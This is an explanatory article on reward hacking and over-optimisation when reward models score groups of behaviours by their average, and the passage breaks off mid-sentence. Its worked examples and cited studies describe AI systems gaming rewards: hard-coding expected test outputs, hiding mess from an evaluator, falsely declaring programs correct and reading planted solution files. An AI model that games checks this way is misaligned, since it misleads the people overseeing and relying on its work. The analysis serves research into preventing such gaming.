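# Reward hacking and over-optimisation when a reward model scores groups of behaviours by their average

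## What is a coarse, averaged reward model?

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a piece of an AI system's behaviour and returns a number estimating how good people would judge it to be. Developers train the system on these numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent and low-scoring behaviour becomes rarer. The technique is most useful for tasks where nobody can write down a rule for good behaviour, such as writing a faithful summary or a helpful reply.

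A reward model is coarse when it gives the same score to every behaviour in a group. That score is usually the average of evaluators' judgements of the group's members, weighted by how often each occurred during evaluation. Training changes those frequencies, so an average that was correct for the behaviour people judged can be wrong for the trained system.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

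Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward. At each step, the system is in some *state*, takes an *action*, and arrives in a new state. Each step is a *transition*, and the full sequence from start to finish is a *trajectory*. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. For chatbots, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the complete response as the action, so each exchange is one step. A system that edits files and runs programs may take hundreds of steps.

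The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ (a number below 1) that makes later rewards count for less. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write the expected return of a policy π under a reward function R as

$$J(\pi,R) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The factor (1−γ) makes the weights on the steps sum to one, so J is a weighted average of reward per step. The *occupancy measure* $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is how often policy π takes action a in state s, with steps weighted the same way. The return is then $J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return, even if they visit states in a different order.

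Designers rarely have the reward function they want. The *true reward* is the value they want to score a behaviour by, and the *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises. In a traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues study, the true reward is the negative of total commute time and the proxy is average vehicle speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving, which is why a designer might pick speed.

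### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback gets its proxy from people's judgements. It starts from a *reference policy*, typically a language model already trained to imitate good answers. Evaluators then rate its responses or, more often, compare them in pairs. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma", while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the information might be out of date. The annotator chose the second answer.

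Next, developers fit a reward model to the choices. The standard tool is the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability that an evaluator chooses response y over response y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

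Finally, developers train the policy to earn a high score, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is a constant times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the reference policy. This divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

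### Cells and their averages

Divide the possible transitions, or the possible trajectories, into groups that do not overlap and together cover everything. The division is a *partition* and each group is a *cell*. The score from a coarse reward model depends only on the cell, and in the averaged kind it is the *cell average*:

$$\text{score}(C)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R\mid C]=\frac{\sum_{x\in C}p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,R(x)}{\sum_{x\in C}p_{\text{ref}}(x)},$$

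where $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is how often the reference policy produces the behaviour x. When the cells contain state-action pairs, this is the occupancy measure.

Suppose the reward model for a coding assistant groups every patch that passes the project's tests into one cell, and that this cell contains four patches.

| Patch | Share of the cell under the reference policy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
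| Clean fix | 50% | 8 |
| Fix in clumsy code | 20% | 7 |
| Fix that slows the program down | 10% | 6 |
| Expected test outputs hard-coded, bug still present | 20% | 0 |

The cell average is 0.5×8 + 0.2×7 + 0.1×6 + 0.2×0 = 6. No other single number does better by squared error. With a score of 6 the mean squared error is 0.5×4 + 0.2×1 + 0.1×0 + 0.2×36 = 9.4, and with a score of 5 or 7 it is 10.4. The unweighted mean of the four rewards, 5.25, gives about 9.96. In general, for any constant c,

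$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[(R-c)^2\mid C]=\text{Var}_{\text{ref}}(R\mid C)+\big(c-\text{score}(C)\big)^2,$$

because deviations from a mean average out to zero and the cross term vanishes. The second term is smallest at the cell average, and the first stays put unless somebody splits the cell. So a reward model that sees only the cell, fitted by least squares to accurate ratings, settles on the cell average once it has enough data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general version of this for regression on data where some of what influenced the ratings is missing from the model's input.

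By the same arithmetic, if each cell's average is weighted by how often the reference policy lands in that cell, the total is exactly the policy's true return. The equality also holds, with the new weights, for any policy that changes how often it lands in each cell but not the mix of behaviours inside it. It need not hold for a policy that shifts towards hard-coded patches, each of which still scores 6.

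### Why comparisons need not give the average

Most reward models learn from comparisons, and for these models the cell average only approximates the learned score. Suppose the example has a second cell, containing patches that fail one obsolete test and are all worth 6.5. An evaluator who inspects one patch from each cell and always picks the better one will choose the passing patch when it is worth 7 or 8, which is 70% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model given only the cells reproduces this 70% by scoring passing patches higher by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, even though their average value is lower (6 versus 6.5).

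Noise in the evaluators' choices does not fix this problem. Even if evaluators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly when comparing individual patches, passing patches still win 57% of the time and get the higher score. Each comparison records only which patch won, not by how much, so a patch that falls short by half a point gets the same single loss as a worthless one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks alternatives by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating the other alternatives. The result assumes unlimited comparisons between evenly sampled pairs, and that each alternative can be given any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, each alternative's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the score,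 so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by actual average win rate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ordering matches the ordering by average when the deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every alternative, under a mild further condition on that distribution. The patch example doesn't meet this requirement because one cell mixes excellent and worthless work while the other is uniform. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ordering by average from comparisons alone, however many it gets.

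They tested the theory on synthetic data in which each alternative was a number a between 0 and 1. Utility was a below 0.8, and from 0.8 up it was either 2a or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip, so average utility equals a throughout. The fitted scores instead followed the Borda count, which by the paper's definitions is 0.89 at a = 0.79 but only 0.5 at a = 0.9.

The exact cell average is still the useful case to study, partly because it contains no estimation error and no distortion from comparisons. If training against it goes wrong, the grouping is the cause.

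### Where coarseness comes from

One source is a single score for many steps. An *outcome reward* judges only the whole trajectory or its final answer, so if it looks just at the answer, sound and unsound reasoning that reach the same answer share a cell. (A *process reward* scores each step.)

Averaging also arises when an evaluator cannot tell two behaviours apart. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. The user has to judge a clean-looking log by averaging over what might have happened, weighting each possibility by how likely they believe it is. These weights match those in the cell average only if the user's beliefs match how often the reference policy does each thing.

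Different answers can also get the same score because the scale has only a few levels. An automatic checker for mathematics, for example, may return only right or wrong. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately merge a reward model's continuous scores into a few levels.

Developers often average the scores that several reward models, called an *ensemble*, give the same response. This is different from averaging over a group of responses, though the two are easy to confuse. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that using an ensemble shrinks errors peculiar to one model but leaves errors that all the models share. An ensemble can also separate responses that a single model scores the same, but only if its models group responses differently.

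The other kind of averaging is over different people's ratings of the same response. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, helps a minority a great deal and slightly bores everyone else, so its average value is high even though it loses most comparisons. A reward model can average over raters in this way and still give every response its own score, while a model trained on labels from one perfectly consistent rater can still be very coarse.

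### Reward hacking, over-optimisation and prediction error

*Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that is bad according to the true reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy began apologising persistently, and the training run collapsed.

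Formal definitions of reward hacking differ in whether they depend on the outcome of training. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. This is a property of the two functions, so it can hold before any training. Laidlaw and colleagues require a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and they define hacking as optimising that proxy and ending up with a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy. A coarse averaged reward model meets the correlation requirement unless every cell has the same average, because the covariance of the cell averages with the true reward equals their own variance.

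*Over-optimisation* is the stage of training when proxy reward still rises but true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the term to this literature in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. With more optimisation against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. When they sampled n responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are fitted constants.

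That curve peaks at d = α/2β, where over-optimisation begins, and returns to the starting policy's level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For the reinforcement-learning curve, d(α − β log d), the KL divergence grows by a factor of about 7.4 between the corresponding points. Between those points, a policy is over-optimised but still better than the starting policy, so this is not reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

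An exploit can also appear without any decline in actual performance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a prompt change that raised an automated judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's favoured vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual task, did not change.

Ordinary prediction error differs from both. It is the gap between a score and the true reward on a given set of behaviours, and it exists whether or not anyone trains a policy. Some of it is harmless. A reward model that scores everything three points too high still ranks everything correctly. Random error does more harm, but Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, expected true reward still rises with proxy reward, though more slowly, so noise of this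 kind cannot produce the fall in true reward they observed.

According to Liu and colleagues, the error that matters for training is the error at the behaviour that optimisation selects. A small average error on the original data does not bound it. Wahi suggests measuring the gap between proxy and true return before and after training, then subtracting the first from the second to separate earlier miscalibration from what training added. For exact cell averages, the first gap is zero, so any later gap comes entirely from training.

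## How can a policy exploit an average that is correct?

A cell average describes the reference policy's behaviour, and training produces a different policy. Write P_p(C) for how often a policy p lands in cell C. Its true value and its proxy value are

$$V_{\text{true}}(p)=\sum_C P_p(C)\,\mathbb{E}_p[R\mid C],\qquad V_{\text{proxy}}(p)=\sum_C P_p(C)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R\mid C].$$

Both sums use the new policy's cell frequencies and differ only in the average inside each cell. Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap:

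$$V_{\text{true}}(p)-V_{\text{proxy}}(p)=\sum_C P_p(C)\Big(\mathbb{E}_p[R\mid C]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R\mid C]\Big).$$

This identity holds exactly for any training method, provided the reference policy visits every cell that p visits. The gap is zero at the reference policy, and only a shift within a cell can make it nonzero. Such a shift may still leave the gap at zero, for example if it moves probability only between equally good members.

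The effect of a shift inside a cell depends on how often the policy's behaviour falls in that cell. In the coding example, suppose hard-coded patches grow from 20% to 60% of the passing cell while the three real fixes keep their proportions. The cell's true average falls from 6 to 3, but its score stays at 6. The overall gap between true value and score is −1.5 if half of the assistant's patches pass the tests, and −3 if all of them pass. Training makes high-scoring cells more frequent, so it increases the effect of any harmful shift inside them.

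Researchers often describe over-optimisation as a distribution shift. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls for reward models that are accurate even on states the agent has never visited. In its Atari example, a new agent trained on a frozen reward model earned rising scores from the model while its real game score collapsed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that fitting a reward model to the original policy's responses gives inconsistent estimates for the updated policy, so adding more of those responses may not correct the estimates. With a coarse reward model, the shift can occur without any new behaviour. The evaluators have already seen hard-coded patches, and the average becomes wrong because these patches become more common.

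### A robot that tidies rooms

Suppose a robot tidies rooms, and an evaluator who looks in from the door cannot tell a clean room from one where the robot has hidden the mess.

| Outcome | Frequency under the reference policy | True reward | Cell | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean room | 47.5% | 1 | No visible mess | 0.9 |
| Hidden mess | 2.5% | −1 | No visible mess | 0.9 |
| Visible mess | 50% | 0 | Visible mess | 0 |

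The score of the first cell is (0.475 − 0.025)/0.5 = 0.9. The reference policy's true value and proxy value are both 0.45.

The policy can clean honestly or hide the mess. Honest cleaning succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise leaves visible mess, so its proxy value is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and its true value is 0.7. The proxy value is slightly too low because 5% of the rooms used to calculate the average contained hidden mess, and an honest cleaner leaves none. Hiding the mess always succeeds, so its proxy value is 0.9, but its true value is −1, which is 1.9 lower.

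A robot that hides the mess in a share h of rooms and cleans the rest has a proxy value of 0.63 + 0.27h and a true value of 0.7 − 1.7h, so more hiding raises the proxy value and lowers the true value. Once h passes about 15%, the robot does worse than the reference policy, which makes this reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

Recalculating the average for a different reference policy would not help. If the reference policy hid mess more often and the cell average were 0.4, honest cleaning would earn 0.28 and hiding would earn 0.4. Hiding earns more for any positive average because both strategies earn their reward from the same cell and hiding reaches it more often. Giving hidden mess its own cell would remove the problem.

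### Equal scores and drift

A clean room and a hidden mess earn the same 0.9, so the score itself gives no reason to prefer hiding. To see this, suppose the robot could produce any outcome at will. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If the penalty constant is τ,

$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}.$$

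When two outcomes have the same score, their exponential factors cancel, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. Clean rooms start out 19 times as common as hidden messes and stay that way however weak the penalty is. As visible mess disappears, the true and proxy values both approach 0.9.

Hidden mess still doubles, from 2.5% to 5% of all rooms, because the whole cell grows. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in robots trained to open the middle of several drawers. Their reward model, Robometer, scores camera images against an instruction. Its average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for opening the wrong drawer, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. Training with Robometer raised successes from 17.2% to 27.4% and wrong-drawer failures from 14.1% to 25.0%. The wrong drawer's share of these two outcomes barely changed, from 45% to 48%. Training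 on the simulator's record of success instead raised successes by 13.9 points, with no clear change in wrong-drawer failures. So a reward model that cannot separate good behaviour from bad makes both more common, even when their proportions within the cell barely change.

The formula preserves the ratio, but actual training need not. In a simple model of training, each option has an adjustable weight, which each update changes in proportion to the option's current probability times its lead over the average score. Two options with the same score have the same lead, but the more common one gets the larger update. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that among equally rewarded best options, the one that starts out more common keeps becoming more common relative to the others. The theorem assumes exact updates,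 no KL penalty and at least one worse option.

This effect is harmless for a robot that can choose its outcomes. By the time visible mess has fallen to 1% of rooms, the ratio of clean rooms to hidden messes has grown from 19:1 to about 180:1. If hiding had been more common than cleaning at the start, it would have gained in the same way.

Real updates also depend on which attempts the training run happens to sample. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* simulates this with two equally rewarded actions that start out equally likely. Some runs came to favour one action and some the other. The runs varied less when batches were larger and the learning rate was lower. This is *drift*, a within-cell shift that comes from starting frequencies and luck. It can ruin a training run, but it doesn't systematically favour bad behaviour.

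### Pressure from unequal success

*Pressure* comes instead from a difference in strategies' expected reward. The tidying robot can choose what to attempt but not whether it succeeds, so the formula above applies to strategies, with each strategy's expected score in place of r. Hiding has an expected score 0.27 higher than honest cleaning, so its frequency relative to honest cleaning grows by a factor of e^(0.27/τ), which is larger when the penalty is weaker.

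Suppose the reference policy tries honest cleaning in 67.9% of rooms, hides the mess in 2.5% and does nothing in 29.6%. If cleaning succeeds 70% of the time, this produces the outcomes in the first table. The best policies under weaker and weaker penalties are as follows.

| Penalty constant τ | Honest cleaning | Hiding | Nothing | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.9% | 2.5% | 29.6% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
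| 0.4 | 86.0% | 6.2% | 7.8% | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 86.1% | 12.2% | 1.6% | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 64.6% | 35.4% | 0.1% | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 10.9% | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.87 | −0.81 |

At first the robot mostly replaces doing nothing with honest cleaning, so true reward rises. Once it is rarely idle, further gains in score come from replacing cleaning with hiding, and true reward falls. This rise and fall is over-optimisation, and it happens even though the reward model has no estimation error and the cell average is exactly right for the reference policy.

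Geodesic simulates a similar choice, in which honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and hacking always works. When the two start out equally likely, the policy learns to hack. When hacking starts out rare, the policy can learn honest work first, but it still switches to hacking with enough further training. Because of sampling noise, a few early hacks can also push a run towards hacking even when hacking starts out rare. The post presents these as toy models, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not evidence about language models.

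*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of language models trained on automatically checked tasks, reports that cheating began as true reward levelled off in two models and as it dropped in two others. The plateaus fit the idea that models turn to exploits when they can no longer improve honestly. The drops are harder to interpret, since cheating could have caused them.

### Sources of pressure

The easiest source to observe is a test that bad work can pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) searches for patches that pass a project's tests but behave differently from the accepted fix. Such patches share a cell with correct ones, as in the coding example. The audit compares 28 tasks where the model Sonnet 5.5 found such a patch with other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. Across 134 public submissions, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher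 on the exploitable tasks. This suggests that a cell that admits bad members is easier to enter, though the comparison doesn't measure how many of the extra passes were wrong patches. Loose tests may also let through honest attempts with small faults.

Models hack less often when hacking is harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play Wordle and planted a file containing the solution. There were six levels of difficulty, from a file within easy reach to one that was encrypted and buried in a dense directory tree. Hacking fell steadily as the levels got harder, and two of the models read the file every time at the easiest level but never at the other five.

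The cost of honest play also affects hacking. In *Principled interpretability of reward hacking*, models played tic-tac-toe and chess against a computer opponent and could either hack the game or buy a legitimate hint with points. The most capable models hacked more as the hint became more expensive, while less capable models responded less smoothly. Both experiments measure finished models' choices, so they support the claim that ease and cost affect hacking, but they don't show a policy shifting during training.

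A false claim can also be an easy way to earn reward. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model earns the same reward for declaring a program correct whether or not it is. The honest alternative succeeds only some of the time. The paper cites evidence that finding counterexamples can be harder for models than solving the problem, which would make proving a program wrong harder than falsely declaring it correct.

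Two strategies that succeed equally often can still earn different rewards. Suppose cleaning and hiding always work and both receive the average reward of 0.9, but cleaning takes 30 minutes and hiding takes 5. If the designers subtract 0.01 per minute to encourage speed, cleaning earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and hiding earns 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. Without that penalty, a robot rewarded for every room it finishes in an hour earns 1.8 for cleaning two rooms, which has a true value of 2, and 10.8 for hiding the mess in twelve, which has a true value of −12.

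Limits on what a policy can represent can also lead it to exploit a correct average, though less obviously. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains small policies that choose each symbol by looking only at the previous one, with a reward based only on whether the output is valid. In runs from eight random base models, validity approached 100% and variety collapsed. A policy this simple has to give up variety to be reliably valid, so training favours the outputs it can produce reliably. The policy of this kind that came closest to the paper's target distribution, by one standard measure, produced valid outputs only 43% of the time. The collapse could be mistaken for drift, since all valid outputs earn the same reward.

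Bad behaviour can also spread because it occurs together with behaviour the reward favours. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The researchers then rewarded only correct answers to A questions. The model then acted as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. The reward never covered B questions, so refusal spread only because Alice, who refused them, did better on A questions.

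### When the good behaviour is easier

The same forces can make a coarse score work better than its average suggests. Suppose the room has little to tidy and few places to hide things, so honest cleaning always succeeds and hiding succeeds only 70% of the time, leaving visible mess otherwise. Honest cleaning has a proxy value of 0.9 and a true value of 1, and hiding has a proxy value of 0.63 and a true value of −0.7. The evaluator still can't see hidden mess and the cell average is still 0.9, but training now favours honest cleaning. The within-cell shift is beneficial, and the remaining gap is +0.1 because the proxy undervalues honest cleaning.

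Luo and colleagues found a similar reversal when they trained a robot to stack a red cube on a wooden block with a near-identical cube beside it. The robot initially picked a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. With the wrong cube in the favoured position, training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, training cut such stacks from 18% to zero and raised the success rate above 80%. The same weakness in the reward model was therefore harmful in one arrangement and harmless in the other, and the researchers had predicted both results from the initial policy's scores. The parallel is inexact, because Robometer's scores are not exact cell averages and the pressure in this task came from position instead of ease.

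Judging a coarse reward model therefore requires knowing which members of each cell the policy can reach most easily, and what else it gains by reaching them, as well as the cells and their averages.

### When each action changes its own average

An average can also mislead because the choice of action affects which states are averaged. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives an example with two states and two actions, α and β.

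| Action | Reward in state 0 | Reward in state 1 | Next state | Long-run average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/6 | 1 | Always 0 | 1/6 |
| β | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1/4 |

For an agent that cares only about its immediate reward, α is better in both states. Merging the states gives each action a single value, averaged over the states it leads to. Repeating α keeps the agent in state 0, where α earns 1/6. Repeating β puts the agent in each state half the time, so β earns (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4 on average. β therefore ranks above α in the merged problem.

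If both averages used the same weights on the two states, α would score higher for any choice of weights. The ranking reverses because α's average includes only the poorer state, while half of β's comes from the richer one. The example also works for agents that give some weight to future rewards, as long as the discount factor is below 2/5. Above that, β is the better action in state 0 because it offers a chance of reaching state 1. Hutter notes that other examples produce the reversal at any discount factor below 1.

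Hutter proves that merging states preserves the best policy if each action has the same value in all the merged states, assuming the best choices afterwards. In the example, the same action is best in both states, but its value is 1/6 in one and 1 in the other, so sharing a best action is not enough.

The same reversal can happen in a reward model that takes only the action as input. Suppose the evaluators watch long runs of α and β, so that the model learns scores close to 1/6 and 1/4. Developers then use the model to train a policy for one-step tasks that start in either state equally often. In these tasks α is worth (1/6 + 1)/2 = 7/12 and β is worth 1/4, but the policy learns β because β has the higher score. The score for β is correct, so the trained policy has no gap between its true and proxy values. The error is in the score for α, which the policy rejected, so measuring the gap at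 the trained policy would not reveal it.

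## Is any coarse reward safe to optimise without limit?

The same cell average can ruin training in one setting and do no harm in another, depending on which behaviour is easier. A designer might hope for a coarse reward that never rises while the true reward falls, whatever route training takes. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can randomise freely, the only proxies that guarantee this are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same value.

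### Hackable pairs and simplifications

Two reward functions are *unhackable* on a set of policies if they never rank two policies in the set in opposite orders, and hackable otherwise. *Equivalent* rewards rank all the policies identically, so they are unhackable. A pair is also unhackable if one reward is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, but a trivial reward provides no signal for training.

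A designer would want a coarse reward to be a *simplification*, which is an unhackable proxy that only removes distinctions between policies. It keeps every tie in the true reward and turns at least one strict ranking into a tie, but it never reverses a ranking.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean and earns the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. The designers might ignore the differences between rooms and score each one as 1.

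| Rooms cleaned | Score | True value if kitchen is worth 2 | True value if kitchen is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

With true rewards of [1, 1.5, 2] for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, any two rooms are worth more than any single room, so counting rooms never reverses a ranking. With [1, 1.5, 3], the kitchen alone is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, but it scores 1 and they score 2, so the true reward and the room count are now a hackable pair. Equal scores for the three rooms are safe here only if no room is worth more than the other two combined. Scoring each room by the average reward instead of 1 makes no difference, because it multiplies every total by the same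 number.

### What randomising does

The table assumes that the robot always cleans the same rooms. If it can randomise, even the safe version fails. A robot that cleans only the kitchen has a score of 1 and a true value of 2. A robot that always cleans the attic, and also cleans the bedroom one time in five, has a higher score (1.2) and a lower true value (1.3).

Skalse and colleagues make the same point with a figure of an agent moving along a line. The true reward is a smooth bell curve over positions, and the proxy is a step function that roughly follows it. Each step gives one score to a stretch of positions, so the proxy is a coarse reward and each stretch is a cell.

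For example, suppose four neighbouring positions on the way up the curve have true rewards of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The first two form one cell and the last two form another. If the reference policy visits all four equally often, the cell averages are 1.5 and 6. An agent that stays at the third position gets a true reward of 4 and a score of 6. If it instead moves to one of the two adjacent positions with equal probability, its average true reward rises to (2 + 8)/2 = 5, but its average score falls to (1.5 + 6)/2 = 3.75.

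### Why the problem is general

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning a policy together with every policy close enough to it. The set of all stochastic policies is one example. On any such set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent.

The proof relies on a policy's value being linear in its occupancy measure. Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure. The points with the same true value as a given policy form a flat surface through it, and so do the points with the same proxy value. If the two surfaces cross, they divide the space into four wedges, and in one of these the proxy value is higher and the true value is lower than at the given policy. An open set of policies includes every point near the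 given policy, so some policy lies in that wedge and the pair of rewards is hackable.

The surfaces of an unhackable pair must therefore coincide. The surfaces for other values are parallel to these by linearity, so any two policies that tie under one reward also tie under the other. The two rewards must then rank all policies either identically or in exactly opposite orders, and opposite orders are hackable.

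*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same result by comparing how the two values respond to small policy changes. At each policy, either some small change raises one value and lowers the other, or every small change that raises one also raises the other. If the latter is true throughout the open set, the two rankings are the same. The proof also covers agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

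For a coarse reward, it is easy to construct a reversal from two behaviours in the same cell with different true rewards and a third behaviour from a lower-scoring cell. For example, if the tidying robot can produce any outcome at will, it can leave half the rooms clean and half visibly messy, which gives a proxy value of 0.45 and a true value of 0.5. If it instead hides the mess in 51% of rooms and leaves the rest visibly messy, its proxy value rises to 0.459 and its true value falls to −0.51. The same construction works whenever a policy can move probability freely between three such behaviours.

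Merging is still harmless when the lost differences never affect which policy is better. Suppose a right answer is always worth one point more than a wrong answer to the same question, and every answer to a medical question is worth two extra points. A score based only on right or wrong leaves out the two extra points but ranks all policies correctly, because the policy doesn't choose the questions.

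The theorem still applies when we consider only good policies. Skalse and colleagues show that it holds for the set of all policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best value, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies, because both contain open sets.

A neural network usually has far too few adjustable parameters to set every action probability independently, so the policies it can represent need not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite policy sets without open sets, only some of which allow a simplification, but they have no general rule for such sets. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every coarse reward is hackable for a particular network.

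### When the set of policies is finite

The result is more hopeful for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment, which in the rooms example is the eight fixed choices of rooms. Skalse and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that for every reward function on a finite set of policies, there is another non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with respect to it and not equivalent to it.

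The proof gradually turns the true reward into its negative, which reverses every ranking. Along the way, a strict ranking becomes a tie for the first time, before any ranking has reversed. The reward at that point is the partner, provided the path avoids trivial rewards.

The original theorem required only two policies with different occupancy measures, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this is not enough. If there are only two policies, a reward that ties them is trivial because it ranks all policies equally. The same problem arises whenever all the policies' occupancy measures lie on one line, so the corrected theorem excludes this case.

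A simplification is harder to find because it also has to preserve every tie in the true reward. Theorem 3 compares the number of independent directions in which the policies' occupancy measures differ with the number of independent directions along which the true reward ties policies. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when the first number exceeds the second by at least two. One extra direction only allows the reward to be rescaled, and a second allows its ranking of policies to change. By Corollary 3, a simplification exists if no two policies have the same true value and, again, the occupancy measures don't all lie on one line.

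Skalse and colleagues analyse an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Depending on the ranking, only some pairs of policies can be tied without making the reward trivial. Tying any three policies also ties the fourth.

These theorems guarantee that some simplification exists, but not that a particular coarse reward is one. The robot with the valuable kitchen has only eight fixed choices, yet scoring all rooms equally still misleads it. In practice, the cells depend on what evaluators can see or what a test checks, so they need not match a simplification. Training also usually passes through randomised policies, which the guarantee for deterministic policies doesn't cover.

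### Small reversals and unreachable ones

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". A proxy and true reward count as hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny and training would never visit either policy. The definition also ignores which of the two policies training is likely to move towards. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but training it to wash dishes is very unlikely to lead there. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only the proxy's best policy with the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation-based definition similarly compares only the trained policy with the reference policy.

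One remedy is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for inaccurate models of an environment by counting a reversal only if both differences in value exceed a tolerance. Similarly, with a coarse reward, if every behaviour's true reward is within e of its score, each policy's true value per step is within e of its proxy value, so a change of policy that raises the proxy value can lower the true value by at most 2e.

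A coarse reward is nearly safe, however long training lasts, if the members of each cell have nearly equal true rewards. A small average error is not enough, because the bound depends on the member with the largest error. In the tidying example, hidden mess is worth −1 and scores 0.9, so the largest error, e, is 1.9 and the bound allows a loss of 3.8. This guarantees nothing, because true rewards span only 2 and the loss could never exceed that.

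Whether training reaches a reversal is a separate question. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study it for training on a pass-or-fail check. They assume that the check accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, so correct and wrong responses share the passing cell. Let p be the share of responses that pass and q the share of passing responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is p(1−q), and it changes at the rate

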